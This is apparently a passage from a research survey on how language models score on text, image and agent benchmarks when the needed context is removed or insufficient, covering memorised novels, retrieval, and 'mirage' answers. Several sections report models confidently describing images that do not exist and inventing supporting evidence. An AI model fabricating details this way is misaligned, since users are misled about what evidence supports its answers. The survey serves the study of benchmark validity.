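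That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of producing all 50. By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and could generate a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words.

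Commercial models also reproduce much more of some books than others. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70.3% from Grok 3, just by asking. For most of the copyrighted books they tried, they recovered 10% or less. A low figure doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized a book, because safeguards may stop it from reproducing the text.

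Word-for-word memory probably explains only part of the closed-book scores. Neither study asked the models questions about the books, and GPT-4 answered a third of NovelQA's questions in its own words across 89 novels, few of which are as widely copied as Harry Potter. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model without the text had to answer literary questions and quote its evidence. A second model judged 44.1% of its answers correct, though it returned no verdict on 45 of the 104. No answer, including those judged correct, came with fully accurate quotations, and only 12 mixed accurate fragments with rewritten text.

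A model may also fail on a book that was almost certainly in its training data. *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes a question about the number and names of the victims in *Dracula*. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got it wrong both from memory and with the whole novel in its prompt. To answer, the model must collect deaths from many chapters, so knowing individual passages isn't enough.

### The text, writing about the text, or a good guess

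A model that isn't given the text of a novel can still answer questions about it correctly by remembering the novel itself or what other people have written about it. It can also guess correctly from how similar stories usually go, even if it remembers nothing about the book.

Wang and colleagues suspect that writing about a novel strongly affects which questions a model can answer without the book. Films, reviews and fan fiction repeat the main plot and leave out minor details. These shorter versions also spread more widely, so a model will probably see the main events many times but the details only in the novel. A question about a central character's fate may then be easy without the book, but one about how many candles someone lit at dinner would still be hard.

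*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on questions about films, giving them only the title, year and question. They answered between 38.8% and 40.7% correctly, where chance is 25%, which gives a k of about 0.2. The models could have learned many of those answers from plot summaries, reviews or scripts, or inferred them from cues in the answer options.

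*OWL* (2025) tested whether models could identify a book from a passage or fill in a character's name that had been removed. The models did well on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but scored near zero on some less prominent books. Famous books have both more copies and more discussion online, so either could explain the difference.

RepLiQA has clear examples of good guesses, because its articles are invented, so a model could not have remembered them. One question is what a fictional Dr. Moreno said about lack of sleep. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that it raises the risk of depression and anxiety, which is common medical advice. Another question is what the banshee is an omen of, and anyone who knows Irish folklore can answer "death".

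Genre can give away an answer in the same way. One of *MGAL*'s sample questions, from a part of the benchmark that the no-context run didn't cover, asks what two paragraphs show about the UN's approach to its goals. The options are innovation, independence, collaboration and competition. A reader who has seen a few UN reports would choose collaboration without reading either paragraph.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, needed stories that its six models didn't know, and tried to separate memory from guessing. The researchers checked whether each model could:

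- identify a story from its first 300 words;
- restore a hidden character name;
- continue a 60-word extract exactly;
- predict the ending from the title and a summary of the setup;
- describe the story from its title, author and place of publication.

If a model continues an extract exactly, that is good evidence that it has memorized the text. If it describes a story from the title, it could be drawing on a review. Predicting an ending is the weakest evidence, and the researchers didn't count an ending as remembered if it followed the conventions of the genre. They checked the apparent signs of memory by hand and traced them to easily guessed names, repeated scene headings and technical faults. They replaced one story because any model could guess the missing names.

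### Memory that the question alone does not reveal

A model may benefit from having seen a passage in training even when it can't answer the question without it. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested this with Wikipedia passages that volunteers had edited over the years. They used six question-answering datasets and eight small open models whose training data is public, which let them compare each edited passage with the version a model had seen. They kept only edits that preserved the answer and excluded questions that the model answered correctly without the passage.

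Accuracy generally fell as the passages differed more from the training version. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% on the most familiar passages and 12.5% on the least familiar. People's accuracy didn't fall consistently, so the edits probably hadn't made the questions unanswerable. The decline was much smaller on HotpotQA.

Under the exclusion rule, if a model answered "yes" to a BoolQ question without the passage and the question stayed in the test, the correct answer must be "no". A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would always be wrong, while one that guessed at random would be right half the time. OLMo scored only 12.5%, which suggests that it often kept its original answer or failed to give a clear one.

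Wu and colleagues' results don't show why familiar passages help. The model may process familiar wording more easily, or the passage may trigger recall of a memorized answer that the question alone didn't. In the second case, the model would answer correctly with the passage and wrongly without it, just as it would if it had taken the answer from the passage.

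## Correct answers from retrieved passages that do not contain the answer

Removing the whole context is an artificial test, because in ordinary use a model is more likely to receive a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the fact it needs. This happens often in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model should base its answer on those passages.

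### When a context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question asking which famous laboratory had the room that supposedly gave the web error "404" its number. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is relevant but insufficient.

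A plausible answer only has to be of the right type, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so a passage that gives the wrong birthplace still counts as sufficient. The reader may combine facts from the context but may not assume connections that the context leaves out. A passage that says only that Ali lives in Paris doesn't sufficiently answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

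Sufficiency differs from entailment, which is whether the context establishes a particular answer. A context that entails the answer in the key is always sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail that answer. For example, a passage may describe a different person with the same name and so support a different answer. A RAG system can check sufficiency before answering because the check doesn't need an answer key, but the check doesn't show whether the model uses the context.

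Joren and colleagues labelled contexts in bulk using Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 83% for an entailment model and 81% for searching the context for the reference answer. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini made four errors in each direction, so four of the 53 contexts it labelled insufficient were sufficient. At that rate, mislabelled contexts could explain only a small part of the results below.

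A language model used as a rater may also fill gaps in a passage from its own memory and call it sufficient. For this reason, *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) excludes questions that models can answer without context. In the experiments by Joren and colleagues, such errors would have moved some familiar questions out of the insufficient group, which would probably make correct answers in that group look rarer than they are.

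### How often models were right anyway

The researchers tested models on three datasets:

- FreshQA, with 452 questions about facts that change over time and web pages that people chose to support the answers;
- HotpotQA, with 500 sampled questions and five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each;
- Musique, with 500 sampled questions that each require combining two to four facts, and 20 passages supplied with each question.

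Contexts were cut off at 6,000 tokens. The rater judged 77% of the FreshQA contexts sufficient, compared with about 45% of those in the other two datasets.

The leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Individual models varied more widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 33–40% right, depending on the dataset, compared with 67–74% when the context was sufficient. Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, got 7–38% right with insufficient context.

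Insufficient passages also led to many wrong answers. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only some of the questions, so the passages may not account for the whole increase.

Joren and colleagues read through the correct answers and sorted them into eight types.

| Type | How the model could be right | Example |
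|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | A guess has a 50% chance | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? |
| Limited choice | A guess has a fair chance | Which of two bands, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie, has more members? |
| Fragment of a chain of facts | It infers the missing link | The question asks who first voiced the character in the series that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to. The context mentions the game and Mickey Mouse's voice actor, but doesn't connect them |
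| Part of a chain of facts | It knows the missing fact | The question asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in a television comedy. The context lists actresses but not their roles in the comedy |
| Too many steps | It manages complex reasoning | How many cyclists won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year? The context has separate lists of races and winners |
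| Ambiguous question | It guesses which meaning the questioner had in mind | Who is the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*? The film has many cast members |
| Rater error | The context was sufficient, or the answer was wrong | None given |
| Correct without context | It learned the answer in training | None given |

These types overlap. For example, a model might know about the eclipse or guess correctly. The cycling question may not be a case of insufficient context, since someone who cross-referenced the lists might find the whole answer there. The analysis gives no counts, so it doesn't show how much each type contributed to the 35–62%.

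### How much memory explains

Joren and colleagues write in their discussion that knowledge from training "only explains part of the story", but in the caption to their table of types they say they believe the models' success without context "mostly explains" the 35–62%. Both statements can be true, since a main cause may still leave something unexplained, but they give different impressions of memory's role.

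Some of the results support the view that memory explains most of the correct answers models give when the retrieved passages are insufficient. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any context, so it would probably have answered many of those with insufficient passages correctly too. But after removing the questions each model had answered correctly without context, the researchers still found correct answers with insufficient context. Their introduction gives no figure for how many remained, so this doesn't settle whether memory explains most of the effect.

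The remaining answers suggest that an insufficient passage can help. It may supply one link in a chain of facts, or indicate which of two people a question is about, and the model can supply the rest. The model has then used a passage that doesn't fully support its answer.

However, the filter can miss questions that a model can answer from memory, because the model may decline to answer them without context. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it had no context, so the filter would remove nothing for that model and dataset, and any questions it could answer from memory would remain. Lucky guesses can also get past the filter, since a model that wrongly guesses "no" without a passage may correctly guess "yes" with one.

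Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, invented logs of device activity so that models could not have memorized the source. A log might record that a device switched to channel A, and a question might ask which channel it was on at a later time. The researchers cut the logs short and looked for cases where the visible part didn't settle the answer. They proved this for a case by constructing a second valid log with identical visible text but a different answer. In the example, the hidden part could record a switch to channel B.

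In 203 such cases, Qwen3-32B gave the answer found in the full log 87 times (43%), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 85 times (42%). These rates fall within the range that Joren and colleagues found, even though the models could not have remembered anything about the devices. A model could often succeed by assuming that the last visible entry still applied. Guessing from partial evidence can therefore produce similar scores, but memory may still have mattered in the earlier experiments, which used real facts.

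Ordinary accuracy was also misleading in this experiment. Across all 320 questions, Qwen matched 181 answers with shortened logs and 166 with complete ones. Many of the extra matches were lucky, so the higher score is not good evidence that shortening the logs helped. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, and they might do better with it on.

### Instructions to use only the context

Joren and colleagues prompted models to answer from "only the provided search results", but did not tell them what to write if the results lacked the answer. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, used a stricter prompt, telling the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to write "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

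Fasolino mainly studied the effects of altering retrieved passages to state falsehoods, but also ran three comparisons with unaltered text or no text. The model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a laptop, and the questions were about well-known people and places.

| Context | Instruction | Correct (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer from your own knowledge | 83.7 | 0.0 |
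| Retrieved passages | Answer only from the context | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| True but irrelevant passages | Answer only from the context | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The model scored about six points higher with no context than with retrieved passages. With the passages, it failed on eight questions it had answered correctly without them. Fasolino attributes these failures to searches that missed the relevant text. When asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without context, but answered "Not enough information" when given the retrieved passages.

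With irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. It could clearly answer many of the questions without context, so these refusals reflect the prompt's restrictions rather than the model's ability to answer. Context gain, the improvement from retrieval, therefore depends on the baseline. It is 77.6 points relative to the run with irrelevant passages, but −6.1 points relative to the run with no context.

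Neither figure isolates the effect of the passages. As Fasolino acknowledges, an instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense when there is no context, so the run without passages needed a different prompt. It therefore differs from the irrelevant-passage run in both the text supplied and the instruction. To separate the two effects, researchers could supply the irrelevant passages again but allow the model to use its own knowledge. The experiment also used only one model and 37 distinct questions, many of them repeated, so a perfect record of refusals may not hold for other models or questions.

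Fasolino concludes that context replaced the model's own knowledge instead of competing with it. The refusals show that the model needed suitable text before it would answer, but not whether it then took the answer from that text or recalled it.

Other work suggests that models differ in how well they follow such instructions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three models on 100 questions with no supporting evidence. Without an instruction to decline, none of the models declined any question. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions can itself make them less likely to use their own knowledge when passages are irrelevant.

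A strict instruction to follow the context can also lower accuracy when the context supports the right answer, as it did in *MisleadQA* (2026), from 98.7% to 91.3%. The instruction changed several things at once, including how far models could rely on outside knowledge and when they should decline to answer, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop.

Xue and colleagues also told their models to decline, by writing "UNDETERMINED", when the visible log didn't settle the answer. In the 203 cases with insufficient evidence, Qwen declined only 7 times and DeepSeek 21 times. This may differ from Fasolino's result because a shortened log usually contains something that looks like an answer, whereas irrelevant passages don't. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

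Withholding unsupported answers can greatly lower accuracy. *PageRecall* (2026) checked 41 multiple-choice answers about recent machine-learning papers, using a model to judge whether the cited page supported each answer. The model judged 16 answers unsupported, but 15 of them were correct. Withholding all 16 would have reduced accuracy from 90% to 54%. The sample is small, and the same model wrote and judged the answers. It may also have read the papers in training.

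### Passages that give only a category

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested models on passages that narrow down the answer without giving it. One question asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fat, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader group of diseases. They found that models often chose a specific disease anyway, and named this behaviour Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence (CLADE).

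Each question listed five diseases and a sixth option to decline to answer. The researchers compared "family-only" pages with "silent" pages, which discussed the drug but mentioned neither the answer nor its family. Each cell below gives the result for silent pages first, then for family-only pages.

| Share of questions (%) | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8 → 26.5 | 2.5 → 18.1 | 83.8 → 55.3 |
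| OLMo 2 7B | 30.6 → 37.2 | 24.4 → 44.7 | 45.0 → 18.1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 15.0 → 30.2 | 10.0 → 26.5 | 75.0 → 43.3 |

All three models declined less often when the page gave the family. But the two kinds of page came with different questions, and the family-only questions drew more wrong guesses even without a page. To allow for this, the researchers compared the models' behaviour with each kind of page to their behaviour with no page. Silent pages raised the share of declined questions by 28.5 points, while family-only pages raised it by 14.7. The 13.8-point difference came mainly from OLMo and Granite, and Qwen showed almost none.

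The researchers then took 130 questions whose pages did name the exact disease and made two versions of each page. In one, they replaced the disease's name with the name of its disease family. In the other, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Models declined to answer 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted. Their rate of wrong answers was 5.1 points higher, so their rate of correct answers was about 12 points higher.

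Changing only the page changed the answers, which is direct evidence that the models used the page, even though it didn't support any specific disease. The family name may have let models rule out some options or encouraged them to give an answer they already knew, but the correct answers alone don't show which.

To build such pairs, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) used a model to rewrite 1,000 contexts for questions that depend on a single passage, with the aim of removing the evidence for the answer. Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten contexts and kept 762. Without this check, some contexts labelled insufficient might still have contained enough evidence.

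A partial clue can also cause a model to miss a question it answers correctly without the clue. OLMo answered the lovastatin question correctly without a page, but chose a related disease when given a page that discussed hyperlipidemia. For another drug, moxifloxacin, the page mentioned only pneumonia, and the expected answer was pneumonia caused by a particular bacterium. All five models in the study picked some kind of bacterial pneumonia rather than declining to answer.

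Rayeed and colleagues told models to decline when a page gave only a broad category. This raised the share of declined questions by 15.2 points on pages that gave only the family, but also by 9.1 points on pages that stated the exact answer, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The instruction made models more likely to decline in general but did not make them better at identifying evidence that was too broad.

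The pattern also appeared with questions about which species eat, hunt, pollinate or live on others. When a page gave only the genus or family of the correct species, 22–28% of the answers models offered were correct, close to the 20% expected from picking among five species at random. The corresponding figures for the drug questions were 45–59%, so models did more than guess at random on those.

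Many of the correct answers probably also depended on the answer options. In a check on 120 drug questions without options, no model produced the exact disease from a page that named only the disease family. Depending on the model, 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the family instead. A grader using the answer key would mark "hyperlipidemia" wrong for lovastatin, although it is the most specific answer the page supports.

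## Image questions answered with the image removed

Models often keep much of their score on image questions when the image is removed. Removing an image should lower scores more than removing a passage, because a model's training text may include a famous passage but general text can't reveal what a particular photograph or X-ray shows. As with text, a correct answer in this blind condition shows only that the model didn't need the image, and none of the tests below measures whether the image supports the answer.

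The problem predates current models. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), the best systems that saw the photographs answered 19.43% of questions correctly, while a system that did not see them answered 17.15%. People without the photographs answered only 7.86% correctly, presumably because they had only common sense, whereas the system had learned which answers were frequent.

*MMMU-Pro* (2024) found that text-only models could answer some of the questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Some of these questions didn't require the image, and the models answered others by finding shortcuts in the answer options. *MMMU-Pro* removed questions that at least three of four text-only models could answer, but newer models still answer many of the remaining ones without the image.

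### Leaving out the image without saying so

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the blind condition. In *mirage mode*, the model gets the same prompt as in the ordinary test, but without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, the prompt still tells the model to answer from the microscopy image and select exactly one option. In *guess mode*, the prompt adds that the image has been removed and asks for a best guess.

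The name comes from what models do when nobody tells them the image is missing. The researchers asked 200 open questions about images that did not exist, and every model they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

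The researchers then ran four models in mirage mode on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, and divided each score by the same model's score with images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. These ratios are not corrected for guessing, which alone would get about 50% of the yes-or-no questions right on the radiology test VQA-RAD.

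Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own results show two exceptions, both for Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them. Without images, it therefore kept slightly less than half of its accuracy on these two tests, well below the overall average.

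On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, proprietary models averaged 51.47% without the visual evidence, compared with 25.92% for chance. That gives a k of about 0.34 after correcting for guessing. On *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 49% and 60% without the image and between 57% and 94% with it. GPT-6-Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3% when the image was removed. Scores varied much less without the image than with it, so most of the difference between strong and weak models on this test came from how they used the image.

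### Telling the model that the image is missing

GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues compared them. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23, lower in 5 and the same in 2. If the wording made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes that an image exists. They acknowledge that they did not examine the model's internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis.

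The guess prompt changed several things at once, any of which could have lowered accuracy. It included a statement that the image was missing, an instruction to guess, and a request for a written reason for the choice. These sentences followed an instruction to answer from the image, so the prompt was also contradictory. A model told to guess may put in less effort.

A model may also decline to answer, which a grader counts as wrong. In *MULTI* (2024), GPT-4V and GPT-4o scored 35.6 points higher with images than without them on questions with one image, mainly because they tended to abstain when the image was missing. The prompts in *Mirage* required an answer, which should have reduced refusals but may not have eliminated them. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding sentences to the prompt one at a time and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

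Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages by how models are trained. They compare the best possible model that reads the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, is

I(A; V | Q)

The information that the image V adds about the answer A, once the question Q is known, is the uncertainty about A given Q minus the uncertainty about A given both Q and V. If the answers can mostly be predicted from the questions, this difference is small, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring images.

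Training also never includes a question with its image missing, so it doesn't teach the model what to do in that case. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. This would explain why Gemini-3-Pro so often reported disease when asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, since images tend to enter training collections when they show something noteworthy.

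An imagined image contains no information about the real one, so imagining it can help only by bringing out what the model already knows or can infer from the question. Telling the model that the image is missing could then lower accuracy by discouraging it from imagining one. This explanation would fit the result for GPT-5.1, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test it.

A no-context score depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the test. The best way to measure context gain is to remove the image and change nothing else. Benchmark designers who use a prompt that asks the model to guess to find questions that don't need an image may miss some that models can answer without the image under the ordinary prompt.

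With images removed, Gemini-3-Pro was more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark, as the prompts in the main experiment did. The name may help a model recall leaked questions, or only the kind of answer that is usually correct on that benchmark.

Training can have a similar effect to wording. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when an image was blank or did not match the question. The models treated 45–88% of such images as the right ones before training and 3–18% afterwards. A model trained this way would score very low without images even if it could still work out many of the answers, so a low no-context score doesn't necessarily show that the questions need the image.

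### Training a model on the text alone

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model to measure how much a test's wording reveals about its answers. They removed the images from 100,000 questions in the public training set of ReXVQA, a large four-option test about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, on the remaining text. On ReXVQA's private test set, the model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

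Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because the base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA and its later training used a separate set of questions. Unless the training and test sets contain near-copies of the same questions, the model must have learned regularities that the two sets share. Some of these regularities may be accidents of how the questions were written. Others may be real medical statistics, since a model that has seen 100,000 answers can learn how often each finding occurs.

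The radiologists presumably had no such practice with the answer key, so the comparison is little evidence of who is better at diagnosis. It does show that a model can earn points on the test without reading the X-rays. GPT-5.1 and Gemini may not have relied on the same cues, because a model trained on a test's format can learn patterns that other models don't.

Many image benchmarks have no training set, so this method would not work for them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, solved this by dividing the test into five random parts. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four parts, then scored it on the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so the model answered every question without having trained on it. The model's improvement over its score before training shows how much it learned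 from the rest of the test.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Gain (points) | GPT-4o without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not given |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The Qwen scores are mostly the average probability the model gave the correct option, while GPT-4o's are ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the two are not directly comparable. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

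VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, which makes their answers repetitive. VSI-Bench questions are about the sizes, positions and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, and the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. Some CV-Bench questions are about which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one. A model that has learned these patterns can answer many questions without the image or video.

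A model can also learn such habits without seeing any test question. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 new questions about other rooms, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on these questions and their videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the test videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. These nearly equal gains suggest that much of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding came from learning the usual answers.

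MMMU is different because its questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, so knowing the answer to one gives little help in predicting the next. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mainly to knowledge from training, since using a larger language model raised no-image scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

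The near-zero gain on MMMU therefore doesn't mean that its questions need their images. It also doesn't prove that MMMU has no patterns to learn, because each round of training used fewer than 700 of its questions, and the gain was 5.4 points when the researchers measured ordinary accuracy instead of probability.

The method also reveals weaknesses that don't show up in a single run without images. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two tests looked equally sound. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but 5.4 on MMStar, whose makers had chosen questions that need the image.

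### Removing the questions that models answered blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark in mirage mode, and record which questions each one answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, if it has one, and also remove the questions that this model answers correctly.
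4. Test all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three models, leaving out the optional step. About three quarters of each benchmark disappeared.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| GPT-5.1 right without images | 456 | 877 | 829 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro right without images | 468 | 984 | 858 |
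| Gemini-3-Pro right without images | 335 | 758 | 772 |
| Questions kept | 240 | 514 | 428 |

The removed questions are not all faulty, since three models guessing at random would remove about half of a five-option test. If each model's successes on MicroVQA had been unrelated to the others', the procedure would have kept about 219 questions. It kept 240, so there was no large group of MicroVQA questions that all three models could answer without the image. On MMMU-Pro, unrelated successes would have left about 251 questions, but 428 remained, so the models succeeded on the same questions much more often. This fits the idea that models can answer many MMMU questions from general knowledge, because all three would have learned much of the same material.

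Scores with images mostly fell after cleaning, as shown below.

| Accuracy with images (%) | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers given without visual evidence had inflated the original rankings. But the new gaps are only 2.0 and 1.1 points, or about ten and five questions, so chance could explain either swap. The researchers also warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures of visual skill, or comparing them with the scores of models not used in the cleaning.

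### Reading the questions that needed no image

Counts like these don't show how a model answered a particular question. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual answers from a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images. It used a difficult subset of 627 questions that three other models had all got wrong. Removing the images lowered Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 45.15% to 20.43% and GPT-5-Mini's from 21.32% to 9.75%.

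They then read 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered correctly without the image and found four recurring patterns:

- The text already gave most of the decisive conditions, and the image added little.
- The model could use knowledge of the subject or eliminate options.
- The options, the form of the numbers or a standard type of diagram allowed it to reconstruct the answer.
- In some quantitative science questions, symbols and conditions in the text already determined the reasoning.

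If the text contains everything needed, the model has solved the problem properly without the image. If the model instead worked backwards from the answer options, it used a cue and may not have understood the problem at all.

Lee and colleagues don't say how common each pattern was, and luck may account for many of the 60 answers. Most KMMMU questions are multiple choice, so random guessing should have scored higher than GPT-5-Mini's 9.75%. A reader can often find a plausible explanation for an answer that the model got right by chance.

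The researchers also tested for memorisation by giving models the image and the first 35% of a long question and asking them to continue the text. They found no strong evidence of it. However, GPT-5-Mini declined at least 94% of the time, so the test can't show whether it had seen the questions before.

### A test that models rarely pass without the image

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) contains 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Models must answer in their own words, and another model checks each answer against required points. Reviewers rejected about 85% of the original questions, including many whose answers were plainly visible or open to dispute. People scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%.

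Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, or about 12% of its ordinary accuracy. It tried each question three times and answered 67 questions correctly at least once, but only 4 all three times. Together with the overall score, these counts imply that it got about 28 questions right twice and 35 right once.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly guessing on questions with two possible answers, and the counts are consistent with that. If it had flipped a coin on about 70 such questions and got all the others wrong, it would have answered about 9 correctly in all three attempts, 26 in exactly two and 26 in exactly one. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was right in all eight attempts on many questions from the Ukrainian judges' exam, a consistency that requires knowledge or a stable cue.

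The low score also reflects the prompt. In the run without images or videos, GPT-6 Astra was told not to guess and to say so if it lacked information. *Mirage* instead demanded an answer and implied that an image was there. GPT-6 Astra would probably have scored higher if it hadn't been told that the images and videos were missing, though lucky guesses would still have been less likely than on multiple-choice questions because it had to write its own answers.

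GPT-6 Astra sometimes guessed despite the instruction. When asked what had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing", it correctly suggested a flash flood or mudflow, which the wording almost reveals, but then invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence. When asked on which side of a player a puck had passed, it answered correctly on its first attempt without the image, but incorrectly on all three attempts with it.

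## Agents that answer without searching the web or opening the code

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Its context is the material it finds with those tools, so researchers remove the context by taking away the tools. As in the earlier tests, a correct answer then shows only that the agent didn't need its context. Some of the experiments below also test whether the agent uses the context it finds, by changing what it can find or tracing what it does with that material.

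### Answering BrowseComp without the web

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One question asks for the name of a school, given obscure clues that include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question-writers chose short answers that are easy to check. BrowseComp's makers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions.

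*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all tools and found that newer models can still answer many of these questions. MiniMax M2.5, an open model with 230 billion parameters, solved 44.5% without searching, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. Their totals with search were similar, at 73.0% and 69.8%, so the totals alone don't show that DeepSeek depended much more on searching.

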